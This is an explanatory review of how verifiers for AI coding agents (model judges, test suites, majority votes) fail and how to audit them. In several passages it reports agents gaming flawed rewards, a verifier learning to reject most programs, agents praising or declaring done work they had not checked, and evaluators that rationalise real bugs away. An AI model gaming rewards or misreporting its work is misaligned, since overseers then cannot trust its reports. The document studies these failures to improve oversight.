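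Using a verifier to choose among attempts can even lower the score. *SWE-RM* tested four earlier verifiers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, and three of them chose patches that scored below the worker's usual 67.0%. The new verifier did better partly because of its long context. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could rate only 12.5% of the workers' records and reached 67.4%, while one that could read all of them reached 74.4%.

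#### Using the judge's uncertainty

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that ordinary model judges often give two attempts the same score, which happened 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Their method uses these probabilities to compute a weighted average over a 20-level scale, which recovers information that rounding to a single score loses.

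Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 14 for each of two patches. It assigns the remaining 40% to a score of 15 for the first patch and 13 for the second. A conventional judge scores both patches 14, which is a tie, but the probability-weighted averages are 14.4 and 13.6. The method also averages over repeated judgements and several criteria.

To avoid judging every pair of attempts, the method first arranges them in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. It then compares all attempts with the few leaders. With 20 attempts and two leaders, this takes 57 comparisons instead of 190.

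The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than the workers it judged. On Terminal-Bench, finer scoring raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. In an earlier post, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report that choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%, or about four more of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

The 98.9% figure for perfect selection pools attempts from the entire public leaderboard, so it isn't the ceiling for those five attempts. The gap between the method's score and perfect selection is presumably smaller for the actual pool. On SWE-bench Verified, the method reached 78.2%. The post describes a pool of nine attempts per task, three each from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. With a mixed pool, the result should be compared with the best single model's score, since a verifier could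 beat the average just by favouring that model.

### Why a good ranking doesn't give a safe threshold

A verifier that ranks attempts, like a pairwise judge, has to choose one even if all of them are wrong. All 16 of Qwen3-32B's attempts failed on 48.6% of tasks, so even a perfect ranking would have chosen a failing patch on those tasks. A verifier using the written criteria chose a failing patch on 59.4% of tasks, and only about 11 points of that came from ranking badly. To avoid delivering a failing patch when every attempt fails, a verifier has to reject the whole pool, which requires a threshold that works across tasks.

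Suppose a verifier gives these scores:

| Task | Correct attempt | Wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C | None | 0.90 |

When the verifier ranks attempts at the same task by score, it picks the correct attempt whenever there is one. But a threshold applies the same cutoff to every task, and a cutoff high enough to block the wrong answer to task C also blocks the correct answer to task A.

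*SWE-RM* found a real case of this in two verifiers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. The first verifier's AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, was 0.095 higher. It also had a third of the second's calibration error, the average gap between a verifier's scores and the actual success rate. A score of 0.9 is well calibrated if about 90% of attempts with that score are correct. In a sample of eight tasks, the second verifier's scores for correct and wrong attempts overlapped so much that no threshold would have separated them.

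Calibration also depends on the worker. The final verifier's calibration error was 0.047 for Qwen3-Coder-Max but 0.080 for a weaker worker, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

The written criteria had a high AUC of 0.886, and Raghavendra and colleagues used 0.7 as an acceptance threshold in their analysis. Correct patches by Qwen3-32B typically scored between 0.85 and 1.0. But the original developers' patches, which all pass the tests, averaged only 0.82, partly because some criteria specified exactly where to make the edit. A threshold of 0.85 would probably reject many of those patches.

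Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the criteria they failed as useful objections, such as a missed root cause or edge case, and 46% as unhelpful, often because they required one particular solution. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so this isn't an independent audit.

### Choosing what a model learns from

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to imitate a set of examples. For code, another model often writes the problems, the solutions and the tests, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass. A false accept adds a faulty example to the training set. A false reject removes a good example, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees what is missing.

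In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) measured both effects by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on differently filtered synthetic code, usually 70,000 examples. The table shows the average change in the share of benchmark problems the trained model solved on its first attempt.

| Change to the training data | Effect |
|---|---|
| Filter with tests aimed at edge cases instead of simple tests | +3 points |
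| Require two passed tests instead of one | +3 points |
| Use 40% hard and 20% easy problems instead of the reverse | +6 points |
| Use correct instead of incorrect solutions to the same problems | +3 points |

Requiring more than two passed tests made the trained model worse. The stricter filters removed hard problems disproportionately, and the third row suggests why that matters. As an invented example, suppose each generated test is right 90% of the time on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, with independent errors. A correct solution then passes one test at those rates, but it passes all four of four tests 66% of the time on an easy problem and only 24% on a hard one. A filter meant to select correct solutions therefore keeps mostly solutions to easy problems.

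For most programming languages, requiring between 60% and 80% of the tests to pass, rather than all of them, gave the best results. Lowering the requirement helped only when the tests were demanding. On LBPP, a difficult benchmark, lowering it to 70% raised the score by about a point with the edge-case tests but reduced it by half a point with the simple ones.

Gureja and colleagues also had people review 300 Python samples. The reviewers judged only 21% of the simple test suites to be both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. Some of those solutions could still be wrong, but a filter that discards so many plausible ones is wasteful.

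Training on solutions picked by model verifiers worked about as well as training on solutions picked by the edge-case tests. The verifier, either GPT-4.1-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked one solution per problem without running anything. The verifiers' selections overlapped with the tests' selection by only about a third, so similar training results don't mean that they accepted the same work. These results come from fine-tuning one small model, and another model rated the difficulty of the problems.

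### Rewards during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the verifier scores the worker's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the verifier's errors were random, they would mainly slow training down. A correct attempt would earn an average reward of a and a wrong one b, so training would still favour correct work as long as a is larger than b.

Real errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose half of a worker's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. It rejects every incorrect attempt except those with one unusual fault, which it always accepts. The average reward is then 0.50.

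| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Average reward | Compared with the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Ordinary mistake | 45% | 0 | −0.50 |
| Fault that the verifier always accepts | 5% | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The false-accept rate starts at only 10%, but training rewards the fault more than correct work, so the fault spreads and the rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed. This is reward gaming, and it can happen without any intent on the worker's part. A verifier can also game its own training reward. When ARBITER was rewarded only for correct verdicts, it learned to reject most programs.

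Test suites are the usual source of rewards for coding agents, and many have such faults. When Alibaba's researchers built a judge to screen training tasks, about a quarter of the suites it approved didn't match their descriptions.

*SWE-RM* tested whether a reading-only verifier could improve on rewards from tests. It trained the same 30-billion-parameter worker with four kinds of reward. On SWE-bench Verified, tests alone gave 51.8%, and tests plus the verifier's score gave 54.8%. That is 15 tasks out of 500, which could be chance, but the combination also led on four other benchmarks:

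| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and verifier | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

When the verifier alone supplied rewards, the worker improved quickly at first but less later. Training with the poorly calibrated verifier went far worse, although that verifier selected patches about as well. Similarly, when the two verifiers with nearly equal selection gains supplied rewards, one produced steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. The weaker verifiers had lower AUC, worse calibration and different training data, so these runs can't show which difference mattered most.

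The combined reward also limits what the verifier can correct: its score can favour better patches among those with the same test result, but it can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. A patch that passes the tests earns 1 plus the verifier's score, which is between 0 and 1, while a finished patch that fails earns only the score. A correct patch that wrongly fails the tests might therefore earn 0.95, while a wrong patch that passes earns at least 1, even if the verifier scores it at zero.

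## Which verifier failures recur, and why does a second check miss them?

A second check helps only on outputs that the first check misjudged and the second judges correctly. Two checks often misjudge the same outputs because they rely on the same evidence or the same mistaken belief. The table lists the failures that come up most often in this research.

| Failure | Usual direction of error | Observation that would reveal it |
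|---|---|---|
| Missed requirement: the check ignores part of the request | False accept | An output that lacks only that part still passes |
| Invented requirement: the check demands something nobody asked for | False reject | A valid solution of a different kind fails |
| Unreached test: the test never runs the intended code | False accept, or false reject if the test crashes | The result stays the same when someone disables the feature |
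| Missing evidence: the verifier's input leaves out something it needs | Either | The input differs from the original record of the work |
| Trust in the worker's account | False accept | The verdict changes when someone deletes the worker's claims and leaves the work alone |
| Shared error: worker and verifier make the same mistake | False accept | The verifier accepts far more of this worker's real mistakes than of planted ones |
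| Unstable verdict | Either | Repeated runs on the same input disagree |

Missed requirements, invented requirements and unreached tests are faults in what a check examines. A reviewer can look for them by reading the check or running it on altered code, although a missed requirement is easy to overlook, as in the flush case. The other failures are harder to see because the check itself may look sensible.

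### Accepting the worker's own mistakes

The number of wrong outputs that get through depends on the verifier's false-accept rate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this rate be measured on the worker's actual mistakes, because a verifier with good overall accuracy can still have a high false-accept rate. They report no measurements of their own.

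Suppose a worker produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A team tests the verifier by planting errors in correct work and finds that it accepts 10% of them, so the team expects it to accept 20 of the 200 wrong outputs. But the verifier accepts 60% of the worker's own mistakes, which is 120 outputs. If it also accepts all 800 correct outputs, 13% of the accepted outputs are wrong (120 of 920), when the team expected 2.4% (20 of 820).

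These numbers are invented, but such a gap could arise when the worker and the verifier share a mistaken assumption. If both assume that every stored date has the same format, neither will see anything wrong with comparing dates as text. A deliberately planted error, such as a reversed comparison, contradicts what the verifier expects and is much easier to notice.

The closest measurement comes from agents that check their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* Model judges read each record, found the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the agent's later checks. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's tests to determine whether that solution was correct.

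The agents checked their work in more than 99% of runs. They found an error in an average of 61% of the wrong solutions (range 49% to 72%) and passed 90% of the correct ones. When an agent reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but when it found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

That 52% partly reflects how often the agents' first solutions were wrong. Judging by the averages, only about 31% were correct. A pass multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by roughly 2.3, bringing them to about even. If 80% of first solutions had been correct, with the same error rates in checking, about 90% of the solutions that passed would have been correct.

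These agents missed nearly 40% of their own errors. Luo and colleagues didn't test them on planted errors or another agent's work, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the agents' own mistakes were especially hard for them to spot.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 open models judge answers to puzzles, mathematics problems and knowledge questions. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by other models in their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

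Accepted answers were more accurate than the solver's answers overall, but this gain was smallest when a model judged itself and largest when it judged a model from another family. One possible reason is that newer models already check themselves while answering, so a further check by the same model may mostly repeat the earlier one. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The experiments did not involve agents or software, and the models had at most 72 billion parameters.

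If a model's own mistakes are hard for it to catch, it should learn more from practising on them than on another model's. Luo and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen3.5 models on demonstrations by GLM-5.2, a stronger model. In the usual method, GLM-5.2 wrote a solution and then checked it, while in the new one the Qwen model wrote the solution and GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair it. Models trained the new way solved 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points more Terminal-Bench tasks than those trained the usual way. This fits the idea, but the researchers measured tasks solved rather than errors found, so better repairs could explain some of the gain.

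### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using another company's model as the verifier should help if its errors differ from those of the agent's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
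|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this overlap may be less worrying than it looks, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and because two models that both answer correctly will seem to share an error if the answer key is wrong.

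The overlap affects judging. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had chosen the same one.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they err on exactly the same items. Pairs from the same company averaged only about 0.05 higher than other pairs. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

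The value of a second check depends on what share of the first check's misses it catches, as with CP-AGENT's two stages. Suppose each verifier misses 20% of a worker's wrong outputs.

| Correlation between misses | Second verifier's miss rate on the first one's misses | Wrong outputs that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.39 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

With a correlation of 0.39, the second verifier halves the number of false accepts, whereas one with independent errors would remove four fifths of them. Kohli's correlation comes from language questions, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for code.

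Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage in using a verifier from a different model family than the worker. Kohli's results may differ because the judges assessed only sentences that no judge had written, whereas Lu's models sometimes judged their own answers. A verifier from a different family probably avoids the worker's bias toward its own work but still makes the mistakes that most models make. This would explain why one such verifier helps, while adding a third or fourth model helps much less.

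A second check may gain more from new evidence than from a different model. In a study by Luca Zanolini, cited by Wang and colleagues, every reliable way of fooling models that approve payments used a source of evidence the models shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the models' votes blocked 7.4%.

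### Blank steps that looked like approval

A verifier can also lack evidence because of a fault in the software that prepares its input. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such fault in a system that asks models to judge individual steps in an agent's work. Agents often act through a structured tool call without writing a message. The software copied messages and tool results into the judge's input but left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged were blank.

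The judges could answer that the step was an error, that it wasn't, or that they couldn't decide. Each judge saw each input twice, and the system recorded an error only if the judge reported one both times. The table covers inputs that ended at the blank step.

| Judge | Errors recorded on 26 blank wrong steps | Errors recorded on 27 blank correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 13 |
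| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5 sensibly abstained both times on every wrong step whose text was blank. But the system had no category for defective input, so these abstentions counted as "no error recorded", as approvals would have. The other judges often marked blank steps as wrong, and all except GPT-5.6 Terra did so about as often when the missing step was correct as when it was wrong. The same missing evidence therefore led to apparent false accepts from one judge and false rejects from others.

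When Xia and colleagues put the tool calls back, Claude Opus 5 flagged 20 of the 30 wrong steps, up from 2. It also flagged 2 of the 30 correct steps, up from none.

The fault also distorted a research result. The system was supposed to measure whether a judge spots more errors when it can also see what happened later. With the calls missing, showing the judge later events added 15 flags on wrong steps and 2 on correct ones, which looks like a large benefit. With the calls restored, it added 2 flags on wrong steps and none on correct ones. Most of the apparent benefit arose because, without the calls or the later events, the judge's input was nearly empty.

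The system checked each input against its recorded hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and every input matched. But a match shows only that nobody has altered the file since the software wrote it, so the check couldn't detect that the software had left out the calls when writing it.

Checking programs can evidently share errors, as language models do. Xia and colleagues tested two other checking programs, which different writers had produced from the same plan, by planting 34 faults that both could have caught. Both programs missed the same fault, a tool result that belonged to no tool call, because they checked that every call had a result but not that every result had a call. One program also had a hash comparison that could never fail, because it computed both hashes from the same text.

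This is one system with 30 recorded runs, and the researchers chose it because they had already found the fault, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. Wang and colleagues found a different fault while studying failed agent runs. In 25 of 58 runs from one public collection, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A verifier that judged only this answer would have judged the software's filler text instead of an agent's work.

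### Believing what the worker reports

Sometimes a verifier relies on the worker's description even though the evidence is available. Wang and colleagues describe a team of agents that tried to fix a matplotlib bug in which using a slider blocked input to other controls. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, which it couldn't operate. The only output was a message about fonts. The agent's report listed the steps of an interactive test, declared the problem resolved, and ended by saying that the output was just an example. The planning agent thanked it for the test results, stated that someone had tested the solution, and finished the task.

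Here the second agent had the disclaimer but never looked at the test's actual output, so it added no check.

Agents in failed runs often seem not to act on evidence that contradicts their errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), such evidence appeared before the failure. The agents acted on it in only seven of the 68. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

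All of these runs failed, so we can't tell from them how often agents use such evidence successfully. People also haven't checked whether they agree with Claude's annotations. Still, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often. Outside judges also have trouble finding the first mistake. Wang and colleagues report that the best of the six models in that work located it in under a third of runs, although a verifier can reject an output without finding exactly where it went wrong.

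An agent has more reason than any other verifier to believe its own account of its work. A developer at Anthropic who spent several months building web applications with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would have found it mediocre. The problem was worst for visual design, where no test could determine whether the work was good, but the agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with definite answers.

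The developer moved the judging to a separate agent. This evaluator could click through the running application, call its functions and inspect its database, so it didn't have to rely on the builder's report. Before each stage of work, the two agents agreed on the criteria for completing it. The stage for building a level editor in a game-making program had 27 criteria. The stage failed if the evaluator's score in any of four broad areas, such as functionality, fell below a fixed threshold.

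Separating the evaluator from the builder wasn't enough, because the new evaluator was still lenient towards work by a language model. In early runs it found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. The developer repeatedly read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds its verdicts were reasonable, though it still missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't explored. The developer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

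The evaluator seemed to help a lot in one comparison. A single agent built a game-making program whose games didn't respond to the controls, while the full system built one whose games were playable but cost more than 20 times as much to run. The full system also had a planning agent and a more detailed specification, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement. With Opus 4.6, the developer found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the builder could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

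This is a developer's account, with no controlled error rates. The same person adjusted the evaluator and decided when its verdicts were good enough, so the tuning may have fitted it to that person's preferences as well as improved its judgement. If the builder and evaluator misunderstand the request in the same way when they agree on criteria in advance, the criteria will contain the misunderstanding, and careful testing against them won't expose it. The controlled trial of independent critics supports the general approach, but in that trial, too, the critic differed from the worker in ways other than its independence.

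### Why does a majority vote leave some errors in place?

The repeat-run trials in the first section showed that a verifier can change its verdict on the same output, although there are few figures for pass-or-fail verdicts on agents' work.

A common remedy is to run the verifier several times and take the majority verdict. How well this works depends on why the verifier errs. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong outputs in a single run.

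| Source of the errors | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong output has a 20% chance of passing each run | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 15% of wrong outputs always pass, and the others have about a 6% chance | 20% | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| 20% of wrong outputs always pass, and the others never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Voting removes errors that vary from run to run, because the wrong runs are usually a minority, but it can't remove an error that the verifier makes every time. A verifier that always treats dates as having one format will accept the text-date patch in all 15 runs, and that agreement may make the verdict look more reliable.

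Voting can also make a verdict worse, because more votes bring the result closer to whatever the verifier usually decides. If the verifier accepts a particular wrong output in 60% of runs, a majority vote over five runs accepts it 68% of the time, and a majority vote over 15 runs accepts it 79% of the time.

Other ways of combining verdicts are also biased. Xia and colleagues recorded an error only when two answers agreed on it. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of noticing an error each time, that rule would record it only 64% of the time. Recording an error when either answer reported one would raise this to 96%, but it would also wrongly record more errors in correct work.

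Using several different models instead of one is supposed to fix the persistent errors, and it does so only as far as their errors differ. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with the formula that Ma and colleagues applied to similar tests. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, it gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Five judges are equivalent to almost 2.0 independent ones, and adding more judges with this correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6. A simulation predicted that the majority would be right 94% of the time if the judges erred independently. The actual majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a team would need labelled examples to identify that judge.

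Kohli tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy. Raising the temperature to 0.5 and giving more weight to the more accurate judges each made almost no difference. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Picking the best judge from each of the seven companies did not increase the number of independent votes.

The reference labels for the main questions were the majority answers of 100 people, who disagreed on some of them. Models that all sided with the minority would count as sharing an error, even if the minority's answer was defensible. But this can't fully explain the shared errors, because the number of independent votes was also about 2.0 on a set of comparisons with definite right answers.

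The panel's verdict was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when at least one dissented, so a split vote is a good reason to send an output to a person or run a new test. When errors are costly, unanimous verdicts are worth checking too, since 29 of the 319 were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have produced even one unanimous error.

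## How should a verifier be tested before it replaces a test suite?

Suppose the team behind the budget program wants a model verifier to take over from its tests. The team needs to know how often each check accepts wrong patches and rejects correct ones, measured on the same patches. The failures described so far suggest five steps:

1. Collect outputs that the worker really produced, including some that the suite rejects.
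2. Label each one correct or wrong, using evidence that comes from neither check.
3. Add correct solutions that take a different approach and wrong ones that are nearly right, and score these separately.
4. Run the verifier at least twice on every output.
5. For each type of task, report how many wrong outputs each check accepted and how many correct ones it rejected.

### Choosing the outputs

A verifier may miss mistakes in the worker's output that it would catch elsewhere. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites Tsui's study of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their own errors when they checked themselves, but they caught the same errors when these came from outside.

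Testing a verifier on near misses shows where it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a blinded human audit of a verifier on 200 cases, one valid and one invalid answer to each of 100 tasks. The verifier accepted two wrong answers and rejected two correct ones. The errors concerned numerical tolerances and whether two shapes were equivalent, so a set of plainly right and plainly wrong answers probably would not have exposed them. But the wrong answers seem to have been deliberate alterations, so the 2% false-accept rate may not hold for a worker's own mistakes.

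Alternative correct solutions matter because they can expose a checker that accepts only the reference solution. Yin and colleagues made sure that their hidden solutions would do this, and a team's own set should too.

### Why isn't agreement with the old suite enough?

Ranking verifiers by how often they agree with the test suite can put a worse one first. Suppose the worker produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and the suite's only mistake is to pass 40 of the wrong ones. A verifier that copies every verdict of the suite agrees with it 100% of the time and passes the same 40. A perfect verifier rejects those 40, so it agrees with the suite only 96% of the time.

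*VeriCUA* shows how much a benchmark's own errors can change a verifier's measured error rate. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the verifier appeared to accept 28 of about 201 wrong attempts, or 14%. But the benchmark's official check had wrongly failed about 18 of those 28. Relabelling them would leave 10 false accepts among about 183 wrong attempts, or 5.5%. This correction can only lower the verifier's false-accept rate, because it covers only attempts that the verifier accepted and the official check failed. Any wrong attempt that both accepted still counts as a success. An audit therefore needs labels for the outputs on which the two checks disagree and for a random sample of those on which they agree.

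A second model's judgment is a weak substitute for a label. *VeriCUA* reports 81 recorded attempts on which the verifier contradicted the benchmark. A model from another family, which was not shown either verdict, agreed with the verifier on 51 and the benchmark on 20, and was undecided on 10. These judgments all came from models, so they can flag benchmark labels that may be wrong but can't settle whether they are.

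Running the code can check some of a verifier's verdicts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model judged whether newly written tests would block a known way of cheating on a task. It answered yes 92 times, and 61 of those verdicts could be checked by running the tests. The judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases, about half, because the test passed the correct solution and failed the cheat. In 14 cases the test failed the correct solution, and in 16 it passed both the correct solution and the cheat.

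People who label outputs for an audit should not see the verifier's or the test suite's verdict first, because it can influence their labels. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) compared three candidate model graders with software engineers on 293 verdicts, each on a single criterion. Each grader agreed with an engineer 85% or 86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. However, whenever the three models were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. This probably raised the agreement figures, including the one between the engineers.

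### Publish the counts

*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find software flaws, prints the raw counts from its comparison of a judge, Claude Opus 5, with the majority of three people. For one set of 100 acceptance decisions, they are:

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 59 | 7 |
| Judge rejected | 4 | 30 |

The judge agreed with people on 89% of items, but it accepted 19% of those they rejected (7 of 37) and rejected only 6% of those they accepted (4 of 63). Readers can't work out either error rate from the 89% alone. People initially disagreed with each other on 57 of the 600 items in the full comparison. Such items are worth reporting separately because the request may not have one right answer.

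### How many outputs are enough?

Even a perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a substantial error rate. If a verifier accepts none of n wrong outputs, the 95% upper bound on its false-accept rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. A verifier with a true rate at that bound would still get a clean result 5% of the time. The bound rises quickly if there are any errors:

| Wrong outputs tested | No false accepts | One false accept | Three false accepts |
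|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

The two false accepts among 100 wrong answers in the scientific audit are therefore compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

These sample sizes count only wrong outputs. To find 300 of them, the team would have to label about 1,500 outputs if the worker is right 80% of the time, and about 6,000 if it is right 95% of the time. Labelling only the outputs that fail the old suite would take less work, but it would leave out the wrong outputs that the suite misses. It would be better to label every output on which the verifier and the suite disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, and then weight the sample to represent all the agreements. If the team wants a separate bound for each type of task, each type needs its own sample.

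The bounds also assume independent cases, and several attempts at one task are not independent. Suppose the 300 wrong outputs consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the verifier's errors within a task have a correlation of 0.4. By the formula for correlated tests, each group of ten counts as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 2.2 independent cases. The whole set then counts as about 65 cases, so the bound rises back to nearly 5% even if the verifier makes no errors. The human comparison in *sudo L7* shows the same effect. If its 293 verdicts were independent, the margin of error on 85% would be about 4 points either way, but the reported interval runs from 78% to 92% because all the verdicts came from five tasks.

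### What do repeated verdicts reveal?

Some teams accept an output only if the verifier approves it several times. To predict how well this works, let b be the share of wrong outputs accepted in one run and c the share accepted in both of two runs. Han shows that the two runs' errors have the correlation

ρ = (c − b²) / (b(1 − b))

If one run approves 30% of wrong outputs (b) and two runs both approve 15.3% of them (c), the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. Han considers a case where half of the outputs are correct, the verifier never rejects a correct one, and an output needs five approvals. If the errors were independent, 0.24% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% would be, about 20 times as many, because a wrong output that the earlier runs approved is more likely to be approved by the later ones too. These figures come from a simple model,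 not from measurements on real agents, but they show how a team can use two verdicts per output to judge whether five are worth paying for.

### Comparing the losses

An audit can show that the verifier makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, and the team then has to decide which matters more. Suppose 80% of outputs are correct and the audit finds the following rates, which are invented:

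| Per 1,000 outputs | Test suite | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 (20%) | 16 (8%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 16 (2%) | 120 (15%) |
| All errors | 56 | 136 |
| Precision of acceptance | 95.1% | 97.7% |

The verifier prevents 24 false accepts but causes 104 more false rejects. If a false accept costs L and a false reject costs W, the verifier is better only when 24L > 104W, so L must be more than about 4.3 times W. If each output costs K more to check with the verifier, the condition becomes 24L > 104W + 1,000K. The value equation for the Retail gate left out the cost of false rejects, W, which determines the result here.

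W depends on whether a person reviews each rejection or the worker revises the rejected code. The break-even ratio rises with the worker's accuracy. With the same error rates, it would be about 1.1 for a worker that is right half the time and 20.6 for one that is right 95% of the time.

The break-even ratio is also less certain than it looks. If the audit covered only these 1,000 outputs and the two checks' errors were unrelated, the number of prevented false accepts could plausibly be as low as 11 or as high as 37, instead of 24. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even ratio could then be between about 3 and 10.

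Real checks can differ this much. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same DeepSeek model to verify work on collections of items, such as all the files in a folder. Checkers that the model had written in advance accepted 3.5% of wrong results and 77.8% of correct ones. When the model instead judged each result afresh, it accepted 31.7% of wrong results and 98.6% of correct ones. If 80% of results were correct, the checkers would be the better choice when accepting a wrong result does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

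### Run the tests first

The team could keep the suite and also require the verifier's approval. In the invented example, if the suite's errors and the verifier's were unrelated, this would leave only about three false accepts but raise the false rejects to about 134. Each requirement the verifier judges is another chance to reject correct work, so it makes sense to limit it to requirements the tests don't cover.

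Heiner and colleagues follow roughly this division in a benchmark of 60 software tasks. For 44 of them, the system runs automatic checks and passes the results to a model grader as evidence. The grader also inspects and runs the code. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt, 203 concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, a user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations across organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 accompanying tests passed. But the app could already split donations, so it now had two separate systems for the same job, which more tests of the new code wouldn't have revealed.

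*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes using a model to catch patches that pass a test reproducing the bug but are still wrong. People refine a list of criteria once for each bug, and the model applies it to every patch for that bug. On 115 patches, the model accepted 93% of the valid ones, and 94% of its rejections were right. Its acceptances were less reliable, and a fifth were invalid even among the 70% of patches on which the human raters were unanimous. *Abstain and Validate* (2025) also uses a model after fixed checks, in this case builds and regression tests. One model call then writes a specification of the fix, and another judges the patch.

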